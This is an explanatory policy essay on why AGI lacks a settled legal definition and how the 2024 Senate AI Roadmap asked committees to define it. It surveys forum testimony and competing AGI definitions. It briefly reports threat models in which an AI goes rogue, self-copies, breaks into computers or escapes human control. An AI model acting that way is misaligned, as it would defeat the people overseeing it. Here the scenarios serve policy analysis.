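# The unsettled definition of artificial general intelligence and US AI policy

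## AGI, superintelligence and what a legal definition does

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. People disagree about how close to human ability a system must come, at which tasks, and who gets to judge. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls AGI "a contested and high-stakes label" and points to the legal fight between Elon Musk and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The disagreement is also a problem for US legislators, because in May 2024 four senators asked Senate committees to define AGI and base policy on the definition.

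### The vocabulary

Much of the AI in everyday use is narrow. A bank's fraud detector, for example, scores card payments and can do nothing else. General-purpose AI handles many kinds of task, including some that its developer never planned for. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), an Aspen Institute handbook on legal definitions of AI, compares the difference to the one between a calculator and a computer: the more general the machine, the harder it is for its maker to foresee how people will use it. A chatbot that drafts a lease and debugs software is general-purpose in this sense, even if it drafts the lease poorly.

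AGI implies a level of performance as well as that range. A general-purpose model may answer a tax question well but be a very poor substitute for an accountant over a month. By most definitions, an AGI could do the mental work of both an accountant and a paralegal.

An AGI could do the work of a good chemist, but an artificial superintelligence would do chemistry that no living chemist could match, and likewise in most other fields. Definitions of superintelligence also vary. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) requires only that AI agents generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) requires AI to outstrip humans in almost all meaningful fields. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses danger rather than breadth, defining superintelligence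 as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system that could design a lethal pandemic but wrote poor legal briefs and novels might fail the definition in *From Slaves to Synths?* but meet the treaty's.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026 without having changed, but an AGI would still be an AGI after a competitor released something better. California and New York have both passed laws covering frontier models, and each law or order that uses the idea sets its own threshold.

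### The federal definition of AI

Congress has defined AI but not AGI. The AI definition, enacted in January 2021, is in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." Such a system uses inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to come up with options for information or action.

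A streaming service's film recommender meets every element of this definition. The company sets the objective of keeping subscribers watching, and the software uses each subscriber's viewing history to build a statistical model of that person's taste and rank films on the home screen. A frontier model that writes software also meets every element. People set the objective, and the model takes in the request and the existing code and uses patterns from its training to determine what to write. The definition does not depend on how broad a system's abilities are or how they compare with a person's, so a law that used it alone to regulate AGI would also regulate the film recommender.

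Nathan Walker, who wrote the entry on this definition in Adams and colleagues, says one of its weaknesses is that it does not separate general-purpose from narrow AI. Walker also notes that the definition lacks the word "generate", since it predates ChatGPT, but argues that it still covers generative AI because prediction underlies generation. Walker's proposed rewrite adds the word and mentions both general-purpose and narrow systems, but it keeps both under one term, so it would not single out AGI either.

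An older federal definition, from the 2018 defense authorization act, also fails to separate AGI from other AI. It gives five alternative descriptions of AI. The closest to AGI is a system "designed to think or act like a human", but the same clause includes neural networks, so it would cover a spam filter that uses one.

The breadth of these definitions still suits the purposes Congress wrote them for. The 2021 text was meant to give federal agencies a common vocabulary, and the 2018 text helped the Pentagon organize and pay for AI programs. Mark Dalton, writing on the 2018 text in the same handbook, argues that the trouble comes later, when drafters reuse a definition that suits budgeting in regulation that needs more precision. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI handled this in the usual way, by repeating the 9401(3) definition and adding a second, much narrower term, "dual-use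 foundation model", which combined size, breadth and dangerous abilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Speed limits and reckless driving

The difficulty of writing a narrower term predates computers, and Montana's speed law is a clear example. In 1996 the state's basic speed rule set no numerical limit. It required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, their brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

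In March 1996, a Montana highway patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new Camaro at 85 miles per hour on a dry road with hardly any traffic. The officer thought 85 was too fast but gave no opinion on what speed would have been acceptable. When asked in court what speed would be safely legal for a new car on a clear day on an open interstate, the state's Attorney General answered, "it depends." About 190 officers were on the road, each applying the rule by individual judgment. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed rule because an average driver could not know at what speed the offense began, and because the legislature had left the policy question of how fast is too fast to police, judges and juries.

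The next day the same court, in a second *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), upheld two convictions of the same man for reckless driving. Officers had clocked Stanko at 117 and 121 miles per hour coming over hill crests on a narrow road. The reckless driving statute, which also has no number in it, forbids driving "in willful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons or property." Stanko's vagueness argument failed because he could not show that this wording left any reasonable doubt about going 117 over a blind hill. An open-ended standard can survive a vagueness challenge when the conduct clearly violates it.

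Montana eventually set a speed limit of 75 miles per hour on its interstates, day and night, according to the Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*. A numeric limit lets drivers know in advance what is illegal, but it matches the danger only roughly. Legislatures set speed limits for good weather, free-flowing traffic and good visibility, as the National Academies explain, and expect drivers to slow down when conditions get worse. A driver doing 74 in a blizzard is therefore within the limit, while Stanko's 85 on an empty, dry road is over it. Justice Terry Trieweiler, who wrote the first Stanko opinion, also noted in a separate opinion in the second that no one speed is reckless in both a 1998 Porsche and a 1981 Dodge Aries.

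Legal scholars call a 75 mph speed limit a rule and a ban on reckless driving a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when somebody judges what happened. States sensibly use both for driving. Lawmakers writing AI laws have the same choice between a number that everyone can check and a description that comes closer to the danger.

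### Catching too much and too little

The blizzard and the empty road illustrate two kinds of error that any legal definition can make. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) describes a definition as over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation given the law's purpose, and as under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that should be covered. On this account, a good definition must avoid both errors and be precise and understandable, and it should also be practicable and flexible. Some of these requirements conflict, most obviously flexibility and precision.

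A law aimed at AGI would be over-inclusive if it covered the film recommender, but it could just as easily be under-inclusive. Suppose a statute defined AGI as a system that equals humans at *every* mental task. A developer could then build a system that outperformed every virologist and programmer, and avoid the law by showing that the system was bad at judging the tone of a condolence letter.

A single definition can be both too broad and too narrow. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose wording many AI laws copy, now defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs. In Adams and colleagues' handbook, Margaret Mitchell objects that this covers a conventional weather forecast, which hardly anyone calls AI, and misses older rule-based AI programs, which do not infer anything. But Rumman Chowdhury,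 in the same handbook, reads nearly identical wording in Colorado's AI law as covering rule-based systems. If specialists disagree about whether "infers" covers these systems, company lawyers will also have trouble deciding whether the law applies to them.

Drafters often deal with this by keeping the definition of AI broad and limiting the law's scope elsewhere. Colorado's main duties, for instance, fall on systems that make consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or credit, so they mostly don't cover a spell-checker. In the handbook's closing chapter, Nicholas Garcia suggests that some laws need no definition of AI, because they can forbid the harm directly, whatever tool causes it. That works well for discrimination or fraud, but less well for a law meant to apply before a dangerous system exists, because no harm has occurred yet.

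### The four jobs of a legal trigger

A legal trigger is the condition that brings a system or a company under a law's duties or prohibitions. The speed limit works as a trigger because the law specifies four things: the property of concern, a test for it, who decides, and how the test can be updated. The concern is driving too fast for safety, and the test compares a radar reading with the posted number. A patrol officer decides first, and then a court. The legislature can change the number, and officials can set their own limit in special zones, usually after an engineering study.

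A dictionary definition of AGI only states the property. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains why a statute needs more. Authorities and courts have to apply a legal definition consistently without deep technical expertise, so each element should match something they can observe or find in documents. "Roughly matches human ability" does not meet that standard until someone specifies which humans, which tasks and which exam.

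Two existing texts show how drafters have tried to do all four jobs for AI: the European Union's AI Act, together with the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, and the draft superintelligence treaty.

| Job | EU rules on general-purpose AI models | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|
| State the property | Significant generality, and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks | Ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
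| Name the test | More than 10^23 arithmetic operations in training, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | No direct test; unauthorized development beyond the treaty's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence |
| Name who decides | The European Commission | A "Coalition Technical Body" |
| Say how to update it | The Commission issues new guidelines | The Technical Body's work can change the list of dangerous activities |

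In both columns, the test measures something other than the property itself. Nobody can safely test directly whether an AI is able to destroy humanity, so the treaty relies on a presumption about unauthorized work instead. The Commission counts arithmetic operations because developers know that figure, but it admits that the count can mislead. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold may be. Stan Adams, who analyzes the guidelines in the Aspen handbook, notes that the Commission never explained what "competently" means. That is a problem because competence is half of the property. Adams does credit the Commission with putting the threshold in guidelines, which are far easier to revise than the Act.

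The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice by which US courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress can still say in a statute that an agency shall define a given term, so Garcia's conclusion that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies is too strong. But if a bill uses the words "artificial general intelligence" without defining them or telling an agency to do so, judges now have the last word on what they mean.

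### Where vagueness matters

How precise a legal definition must be depends on the consequences for the people it covers. The Constitution sets a minimum for criminal laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), ordinary people must be able to understand what the law forbids, and the wording must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court treats the second requirement as more important. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* explains that courts are more lenient with civil laws, economic regulation and offenses that require proof of intent.

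A statute could make it a crime to develop AGI and define AGI as AI that matches human ability at most mental tasks. If a company had a model that beat professional programmers but failed at some puzzles that children can do, its lawyers could not say whether the next training run was legal. At trial, the prosecution and the defense could each find an expert to support their position on the model. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar case in drug law. A ban on substances "substantially similar" to controlled ones was unconstitutionally vague as applied to the defendants because scientists had no consensus on whether their substance was chemically analogous. Defendants charged under an AGI ban could raise the same defense for as long as experts disagree about what AGI is.

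Such a defense would not always win. Courts presume that statutes are valid and do not strike them down merely because borderline cases are hard. A developer who had announced an intention to build AGI would also have trouble arguing that it did not know what the law covered. Congress could make the law easier to defend by listing specific abilities or requiring proof of intent. Still, a loose definition could do harm even if it never reached a court, by discouraging lawful research or letting officials choose which company to pursue. And if a court did void the law, the systems that worried Congress would be left unrestricted.

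A study mandate carries none of those risks. If Congress orders an agency to report on AGI, nobody can be imprisoned over the wording, and the agency can state its own working definition and even compare several. Two agencies may still study different things under one name, or an agency may pick the definition that is easiest to write about. These problems are smaller, and readers can spot them and ask for a better report.

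Senators usually revise a bill's wording in committee, whether the bill orders a study or creates a crime. After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate normally refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text in a meeting called a markup, and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Most bills never get that vote, and those that do must still pass both the Senate and the House in identical form before going to the president.

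## What the Senate working group asked for in 2024

Each Senate committee covers its own subjects, and AI is relevant to most committees. A bill on AI in weapons would go to the Armed Services Committee, and one on AI in mortgage lending to the Banking Committee. Early in the Congress that sat from 2023 to 2025, four senators formed the informal Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group to look at AI as a whole. They were Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader; Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat; and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The group could not mark up bills or send them to the floor, but it could make recommendations. It published them in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page report better known as the Roadmap. The request to define AGI is on page 19.

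### Nine private meetings

The group began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023. The last was the first classified briefing for the whole Senate that dealt only with AI. Miller (2023) reports in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* that Schumer had already announced a series of "AI Insight Forums" in June, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough.

The nine forums took place between September 13 and December 6. The first was a general session, and the other eight covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, AI risks, and national security. More than 150 experts took part, and the senators moderated. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, attended the opening session. The forums were private,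 so the public record consists of written statements, short official summaries and what participants told reporters.

AGI was a main subject on the morning of December 6, when 17 participants met to discuss AI risks and "doomsday scenarios." In the *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer mentioned the push to develop "Artificial General Intelligence, or super-intelligent AI," as if the two were the same, and said people would see such a system as a "digital god." He then gave each participant thirty seconds or less to state a "p(doom)" for AGI, meaning the probability that it turns out disastrously for humanity, and a "p(hope)."

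One participant called the exercise "surreal" in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) and said the answers varied widely. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, gave a figure in the double digits. Several people said zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Miller that the zeros came almost entirely from people with a financial interest in AI. Russell also rejected the question because, he said, the outcome depends on what people decide to do and shouldn't be forecast like the weather.

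A more basic problem was that the participants' p(doom) figures may not have been comparable, because their written statements suggest that they meant different things by "AGI".

### What the participants meant by AGI

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and a pioneer of modern AI, gave the most usable definition. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, describes AGI as generalist, autonomous systems that match or surpass people "in most or all knowledge work," though "most or all" is still a wide range. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, sets a higher bar, requiring AI to match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension." Russell rules out sentience as a relevant dimension but doesn't list the ones that count. An AI that could do all the desk work of a law firm but couldn't control a robot well enough to load a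 dishwasher would be AGI by Bengio's definition, but it would meet Russell's only if dexterity isn't a relevant dimension.

Russell also notes that some researchers thought AGI already existed in rudimentary form, and cites a Microsoft team that saw "sparks" of it in GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Those researchers must have been using a looser definition than Russell's, since GPT-4 was plainly worse than people at many things.

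Other participants mostly avoided the term or left it undefined. Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) refers to AI that surpasses human performance at most cognitive tasks, and argues that progress would not stop near the human level, just as chess programs did not stop at the level of good human players. If so, AGI would be a brief stage on the way to superintelligence, and Schumer's habit of treating the two as the same would do little harm. Kaplan's *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), written for the AI company Anthropic, refers to "near-human-level systems." *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), written for OpenAI, discusses the benefits of AGI and the company's duty to make it safe, but never defines it. The Washington Examiner's news report on the session, *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, sets a much lower bar than a digital god, describing AGI as AI "smarter than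 the average human."

### How dangerous, and how soon

The participants disagreed even more about the danger. Bourgon thought that building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knew how to give it the right goals would most likely end in human extinction, but that the systems of 2023 posed no such threat. Kaplan also had no imminent concerns about existing systems, but he wanted serious preparation because Anthropic expected AI to have enormous effects, perhaps within a decade. Bengio reported that the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, estimated that AGI was between a few years and a few decades away.

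Bengio also argued that an AI that could design a lethal and highly contagious virus would be very dangerous "even if it struggled with other tasks." This weakens the case for building policy around AGI at all, because a government that waited for AGI before acting could be too late.

Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, saw no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) breaks the scenario into three steps. Ng put the chance that a leading AI goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at under 1 in 1,000. He put the chance that other AI systems then fail to notice and stop it at under 1 in 100, and gave the same estimate for the chance that the rogue system gets the means to kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a probability of under 1 in 10 million over a century.

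Ng presented this as an illustration of the method and admitted that its assumptions were debatable. The method is good because it makes people say which step they disagree about, but the answer depends heavily on how capable the imagined AI is. If the rogue system is capable enough to have even odds of escaping notice, and then even odds of getting the means, the risk comes to 1 in 4,000 with Ng's first figure unchanged, which is 2,500 times higher. Much of the disagreement between Ng and Bourgon could come from imagining AIs with different capabilities, although they also disagreed about how likely an AI was to end up with bad goals.

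Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was also skeptical. Omaar (2023) compares talk of "God-like AI" with the old fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Yet Omaar accepted that policymakers cannot tell which experts are right, and proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would try to reach consensus on a definition of AGI, possibly with several levels, create tests for it, and write a protocol for whom to notify if somebody built it. AI companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could send in reports. Of the statements discussed here, Omaar's comes closest to what the Roadmap later requested.

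Some participants thought AGI was the wrong focus. In *Written Statement*, Haven (2023) argues that the best way to deal with theoretical future risks is to deal with the harm AI is doing to Americans now. Okezue Bell, president of the technology nonprofit Fidutam, told Miller that people disagreed less about whether AGI could be built than about whether it should be the main doomsday scenario to worry about.

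The *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) lists four points of agreement from the session. They cover AI's promise and risks, open-source competition, guardrails, and research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. None of the points addresses what AGI is. Young came closer to that question afterwards when he told reporters that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that the senators needed a vocabulary for them and a way to measure them.

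The national security forum that afternoon had 21 participants. Miller lists AGI among the issues of the morning session but not among those of the afternoon, which were mostly China, procurement, hiring and military uses. Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, does not mention AGI in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, but he did want capability thresholds at which people would "stop and consider" what to do. *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023) does not mention AGI either. Shanahan, a retired general who had set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, asked for continuously updated comparisons of American, Chinese and Russian AI.

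### The passage on page 19

The Roadmap has three sentences on AGI. In the first, the senators recognize "the significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" around general-purpose AI systems achieving AGI. They treat AGI as something the existing kind of AI might become, but don't predict that it will.

In the second sentence, the senators say that people disagree both about what AGI means and about the "threshold by which it will officially be achieved." Agreeing on a definition would not settle the threshold. Economists define a recession as a broad and lasting decline in economic activity, but someone still has to decide whether a particular bad quarter belongs to one. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research looks at the data and announces the dates. AGI has no equivalent committee, so even if everyone adopted Bengio's definition, nobody would have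 the job of choosing a test and a passing score. The word "officially" also implies that someone has the authority to declare AGI achieved. Since nobody does, any company that wants to can make the announcement.

The third sentence encourages "the relevant committees" to define AGI better in consultation with experts, characterize the likelihood of AGI and the magnitude of its risks, and develop a policy framework based on that analysis. The request gives no further detail on the threshold or who would apply it. A committee could satisfy the wording with a definition as loose as Russell's and still have no way of telling whether a given model qualified.

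The order makes sense, since nobody can estimate the likelihood of something undefined. But a committee stuck on the definition never gets to the policy. It could instead work with several definitions and estimate the likelihood of each. If the policy were the same under all of them, the committee could stop arguing about the definition.

The senators asked how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be. To estimate the chance of a disaster, a committee also needs the probability that AGI, once built, causes one. For example, if AGI had a 60 percent chance of arriving within twenty years and a 2 percent chance of then causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 1.2 percent. The people in Schumer's p(doom) round could have disagreed about either number, and thirty seconds was too short to find out which.

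It is odd that this passage is in the chapter on national security, when the forum that dealt with AGI was the one on AI risks. The bullet point just before it probably explains the placement. There, the senators acknowledge that US intelligence agencies monitor AI that adversaries develop, "including artificial general intelligence (AGI)," and they suggest legislation to strengthen that monitoring and keep it going. The analysts doing this work need a definition too, because a report that a Chinese laboratory is close to AGI is of little use if the reader and the writer mean different things by it. (The bullet point just after the AGI passage is about space debris.)

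The placement could also affect the answer. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees are the natural readers of a national security chapter, and they would tend to ask who gets AGI first. The Commerce Committee, which handles most science and technology bills, might care more about whether an American company's AGI was safe to sell. Schumer had raised both concerns in his opening statement by asking whether other countries would also slow down if the United States put guardrails on AGI.

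### A risk regime without AGI

Two pages earlier, the Roadmap's chapter on AI risks does not mention AGI. Experts at the forums had proposed several criteria for deciding which AI systems to regulate, including the amount of computation, the number of parameters in a model, and how people use it. The senators encouraged committees to consider a regime based on what AI systems can do, updated regularly as research advances. Where tests cannot yet measure a capability directly, they suggested exploring "proxy metrics that may be used in the interim." They also wanted a framework for deciding when the government should require an evaluation before release.

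This position falls between two that the senators had heard in December. Bengio supported using training compute as a proxy, because regulators often don't know what an advanced system can do before a company builds it, and the most capable systems needed the most computation. Bengio added that the threshold would have to change as AI became more efficient. Ng compared regulating large models to regulating high-horsepower motors. A 2-horsepower motor can power a blender or a dangerous medical device, so Ng argued that the law should regulate the device. Ng is right that size is a poor guide to use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, unlike a medical device, whose purpose is known when it goes on sale. The senators' wording allows Bengio's proxy temporarily and points toward direct tests of capability in the long run.

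Whether such a regime needs a definition of AGI depends on the rule. The proposals from December 6 would each require somebody to draw a line, but in different places:

| Participant | Proposal | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Developers must show that a potentially catastrophic system is safe before full training and deployment | Training compute, as a proxy for danger |
| Russell | Developers must prove that a system will not do certain unacceptable things | Specific behaviors, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers |
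| Kaplan | Safety and security requirements become stricter by level | The model's potential for catastrophic harm |
| Ng | Regulate applications, with more demands on the largest | The type of use and the number of users |
| Bourgon | Countries agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe | Better than people at most cognitive tasks |
| Omaar | An institute watches for AGI and alerts the world | AGI itself |

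Only Bourgon's and Omaar's proposals require a definition of human-level or superhuman general intelligence. The other four work without one. For example, a rule on models that give serious help with making a pathogen applies regardless of the model's other abilities. Mądry described a similar plan at OpenAI to track persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy separately, and to set thresholds that would trigger changes in security and deployment.

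Some dangers come from a combination of abilities, which is the best argument for keeping AGI as a concept in policy. A model that can plan, persuade people, write software and work alone for weeks might escape human control even if no single test result looked alarming. But regulators could also test for that danger by giving a model long tasks that require all of those abilities. Mass unemployment is a better example, because it depends on how much human work AI can do in total. In its workforce chapter, the Roadmap asks for a policy framework for general-purpose systems that might displace workers, without using the term AGI. Its requests on export controls and on when to classify an AI system as secret likewise refer only to how powerful the system is.

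Rules based on AI capabilities could therefore start before anyone settles what AGI means. A definition would be more useful for long-range planning, monitoring rivals, and any law that restricts AGI specifically. The senators did not explain how the two passages fit together, and someone who read only page 19 might conclude that AI policy had to wait for the definition.

### The charge of delay

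The Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute, two advocacy groups that favored binding rules for advanced AI, criticized the Roadmap for deferring action. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had taken part in the forum on innovation.

The text gives them a good deal of support. The Roadmap is specific about funding. It endorses at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation and names bills to pass, including the CREATE AI Act, which would authorize a national research resource for AI. Neither the chapter on AI risks nor the AGI passage names a bill. Instead, the senators asked committees to "consider," "explore" and "investigate." They did urge companies not to release systems that fail industry standards, but companies were free to ignore the request.

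The senators left the work to committees, which had the formal power over bills that the working group lacked. Rounds told Axios in December 2023 that the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them, because committees would be less willing to take up bills that others had already claimed as their own. Schumer said that the field was too broad to legislate in every area, but that the senators would not hold back where committees had good ideas.

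This defense works better for AGI than for the rest of AI risk. A law regulating AGI in 2024 would have been vague because experts disputed what the term meant. The critics have the stronger case on testing, because a law could have required safety tests for the most capable models without settling that dispute, and several participants had told the senators how they would do it.

Relying on committees also brought back the problem the group had formed to solve. If three committees each took up AGI, the Senate could end up with three definitions. The senators anticipated this, and the Roadmap encourages committees to agree on "shared clear definitions for all key terms," but it doesn't make anyone responsible for getting them to agree. In *AI an Essential National Security Asset*, McMillan (2023), a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, saw value in a single committee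 of both parties and both chambers, like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that once oversaw nuclear technology. Such a committee could have adopted one definition for everyone, though existing committees rarely like giving up jurisdiction.

The request on page 19 named no committee, set no deadline and required no report back. A committee that took it up could have written a definition into a bill quickly, but estimating the likelihood and risk would probably have required hearings or a commissioned study. The committee would also have had little time, because that Congress ended in January 2025, less than eight months after the Roadmap came out, and its unpassed bills lapsed. Rounds returned to the subject later in 2025 with a bill on AGI.

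## The main definitions of AGI and how they judge the same system

In 2024, there were three well-known ways to define AGI. OpenAI looks at how much paid work a system can do. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, judges it by how efficiently it learns new skills. A fourth definition, published in October 2025, scores AI on ten mental abilities.

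GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a good system to apply these definitions to. OpenAI's president said at the launch that it might be the first AGI, and outside groups have since published many test results. OpenAI already has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the argument over whether AGI had arrived was mostly about GPT-6 Astra.

### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." An accounting program that needs a person to approve every entry would fail on autonomy, however accurate it was. A system that only matched human workers would also fail, because the definition requires it to outperform them.

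The charter includes no test, and writing one would first require deciding what "most" refers to. Suppose an AI outperformed people in six occupations out of ten, but those six employed only 30 percent of workers. It would pass if the test counted occupations and fail if it counted workers. The result also depends heavily on whether physical work counts, since roofing and nursing are economically valuable and a chatbot can do neither. The value of work can change too. When software gets good at translation, the price of translation falls, and translators' work becomes a smaller part of the total the AI is measured against.

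OpenAI has defined AGI in more than one way. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans," with no mention of autonomy or the economy. Forlini's (2026) Fortune report, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gives OpenAI's definition differently, as doing *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people. A system that beat people at 70 percent of paid work would be AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under Forlini's version. The term still matters to OpenAI, whose mission, according to *Our principles*, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

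OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes close to the charter's wording. It gives AI systems tasks from dozens of occupations, and professionals compare the results with human work. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, so EconoTimes (2026), in a news report on the model's test scores, treats the economic question as open. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, does include scores for office work. On AutomationBench, for example, Astra scored 41.4 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the score tables compare Astra only with other AI models, so they don't show whether an employee would have done better.

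Other groups have made that comparison. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that an AI system can complete in full. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system completed 2.5 percent when the index came out. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had reached 15.8 percent. That is very fast progress but still far from "most", and the July results do not include Astra.

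Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested Astra on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with an average of 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, in which none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

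Epoch is a single, unusual employer, but its staff work at computers, which should suit an AI model better than most jobs would. If Astra's successor falls short there, Astra very probably doesn't outperform people at most of the work in the economy. The best counterargument is that an employer might happily take two thirds of a job done in minutes for a few dollars, and the charter leaves open whether being cheaper counts as outperforming.

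### Levels of performance and generality

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that the grid separates depth (how well a system performs a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can handle).

The bottom level for an AI is Emerging, which means it is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. Expert starts at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and Virtuoso at the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has separate categories for narrow and general systems, so a chess engine is Superhuman but narrow. "Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so to be Competent at translating Portuguese, an AI has to match the median Portuguese translator,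 which is much harder than matching the median adult.

The grid lets people describe partial progress, which a yes-or-no definition can't do. But someone still has to pick the level at which a system counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in a cell labeled "Emerging AGI", but they thought "Competent AGI", a level no system had reached, was closest to what most people had meant by AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarizes the same paper as saying that no system of the time had reached any level of genuine AGI.

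The percentiles are also less precise than they look, because Morris and colleagues did not supply the tasks. A Competent AGI has to reach the median on most of a wide range of mental tasks, so two testers with different lists could disagree about whether the same system qualifies. Todd criticizes this vagueness in *Do we already have AGI?*. Examples of tasks that models can't do also go out of date quickly. Todd's example was Pokémon, which children could finish and frontier models could not, but OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed.

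*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match, and a procedure for testing AI systems on all of them. It argues that policymakers will struggle to write good rules as long as discussions of AGI rest on so little measurement.

### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already provided a list with scores. It defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who had both taken part in the Senate's forums.

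Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists have given people mental tests for over a century and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The theory describes those groups, and most modern intelligence tests follow it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues adapted a version with sixteen broad abilities. They left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten machine abilities from the rest.

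Each ability is worth 10 percent of the total. The published scores for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, are as follows.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
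| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
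| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

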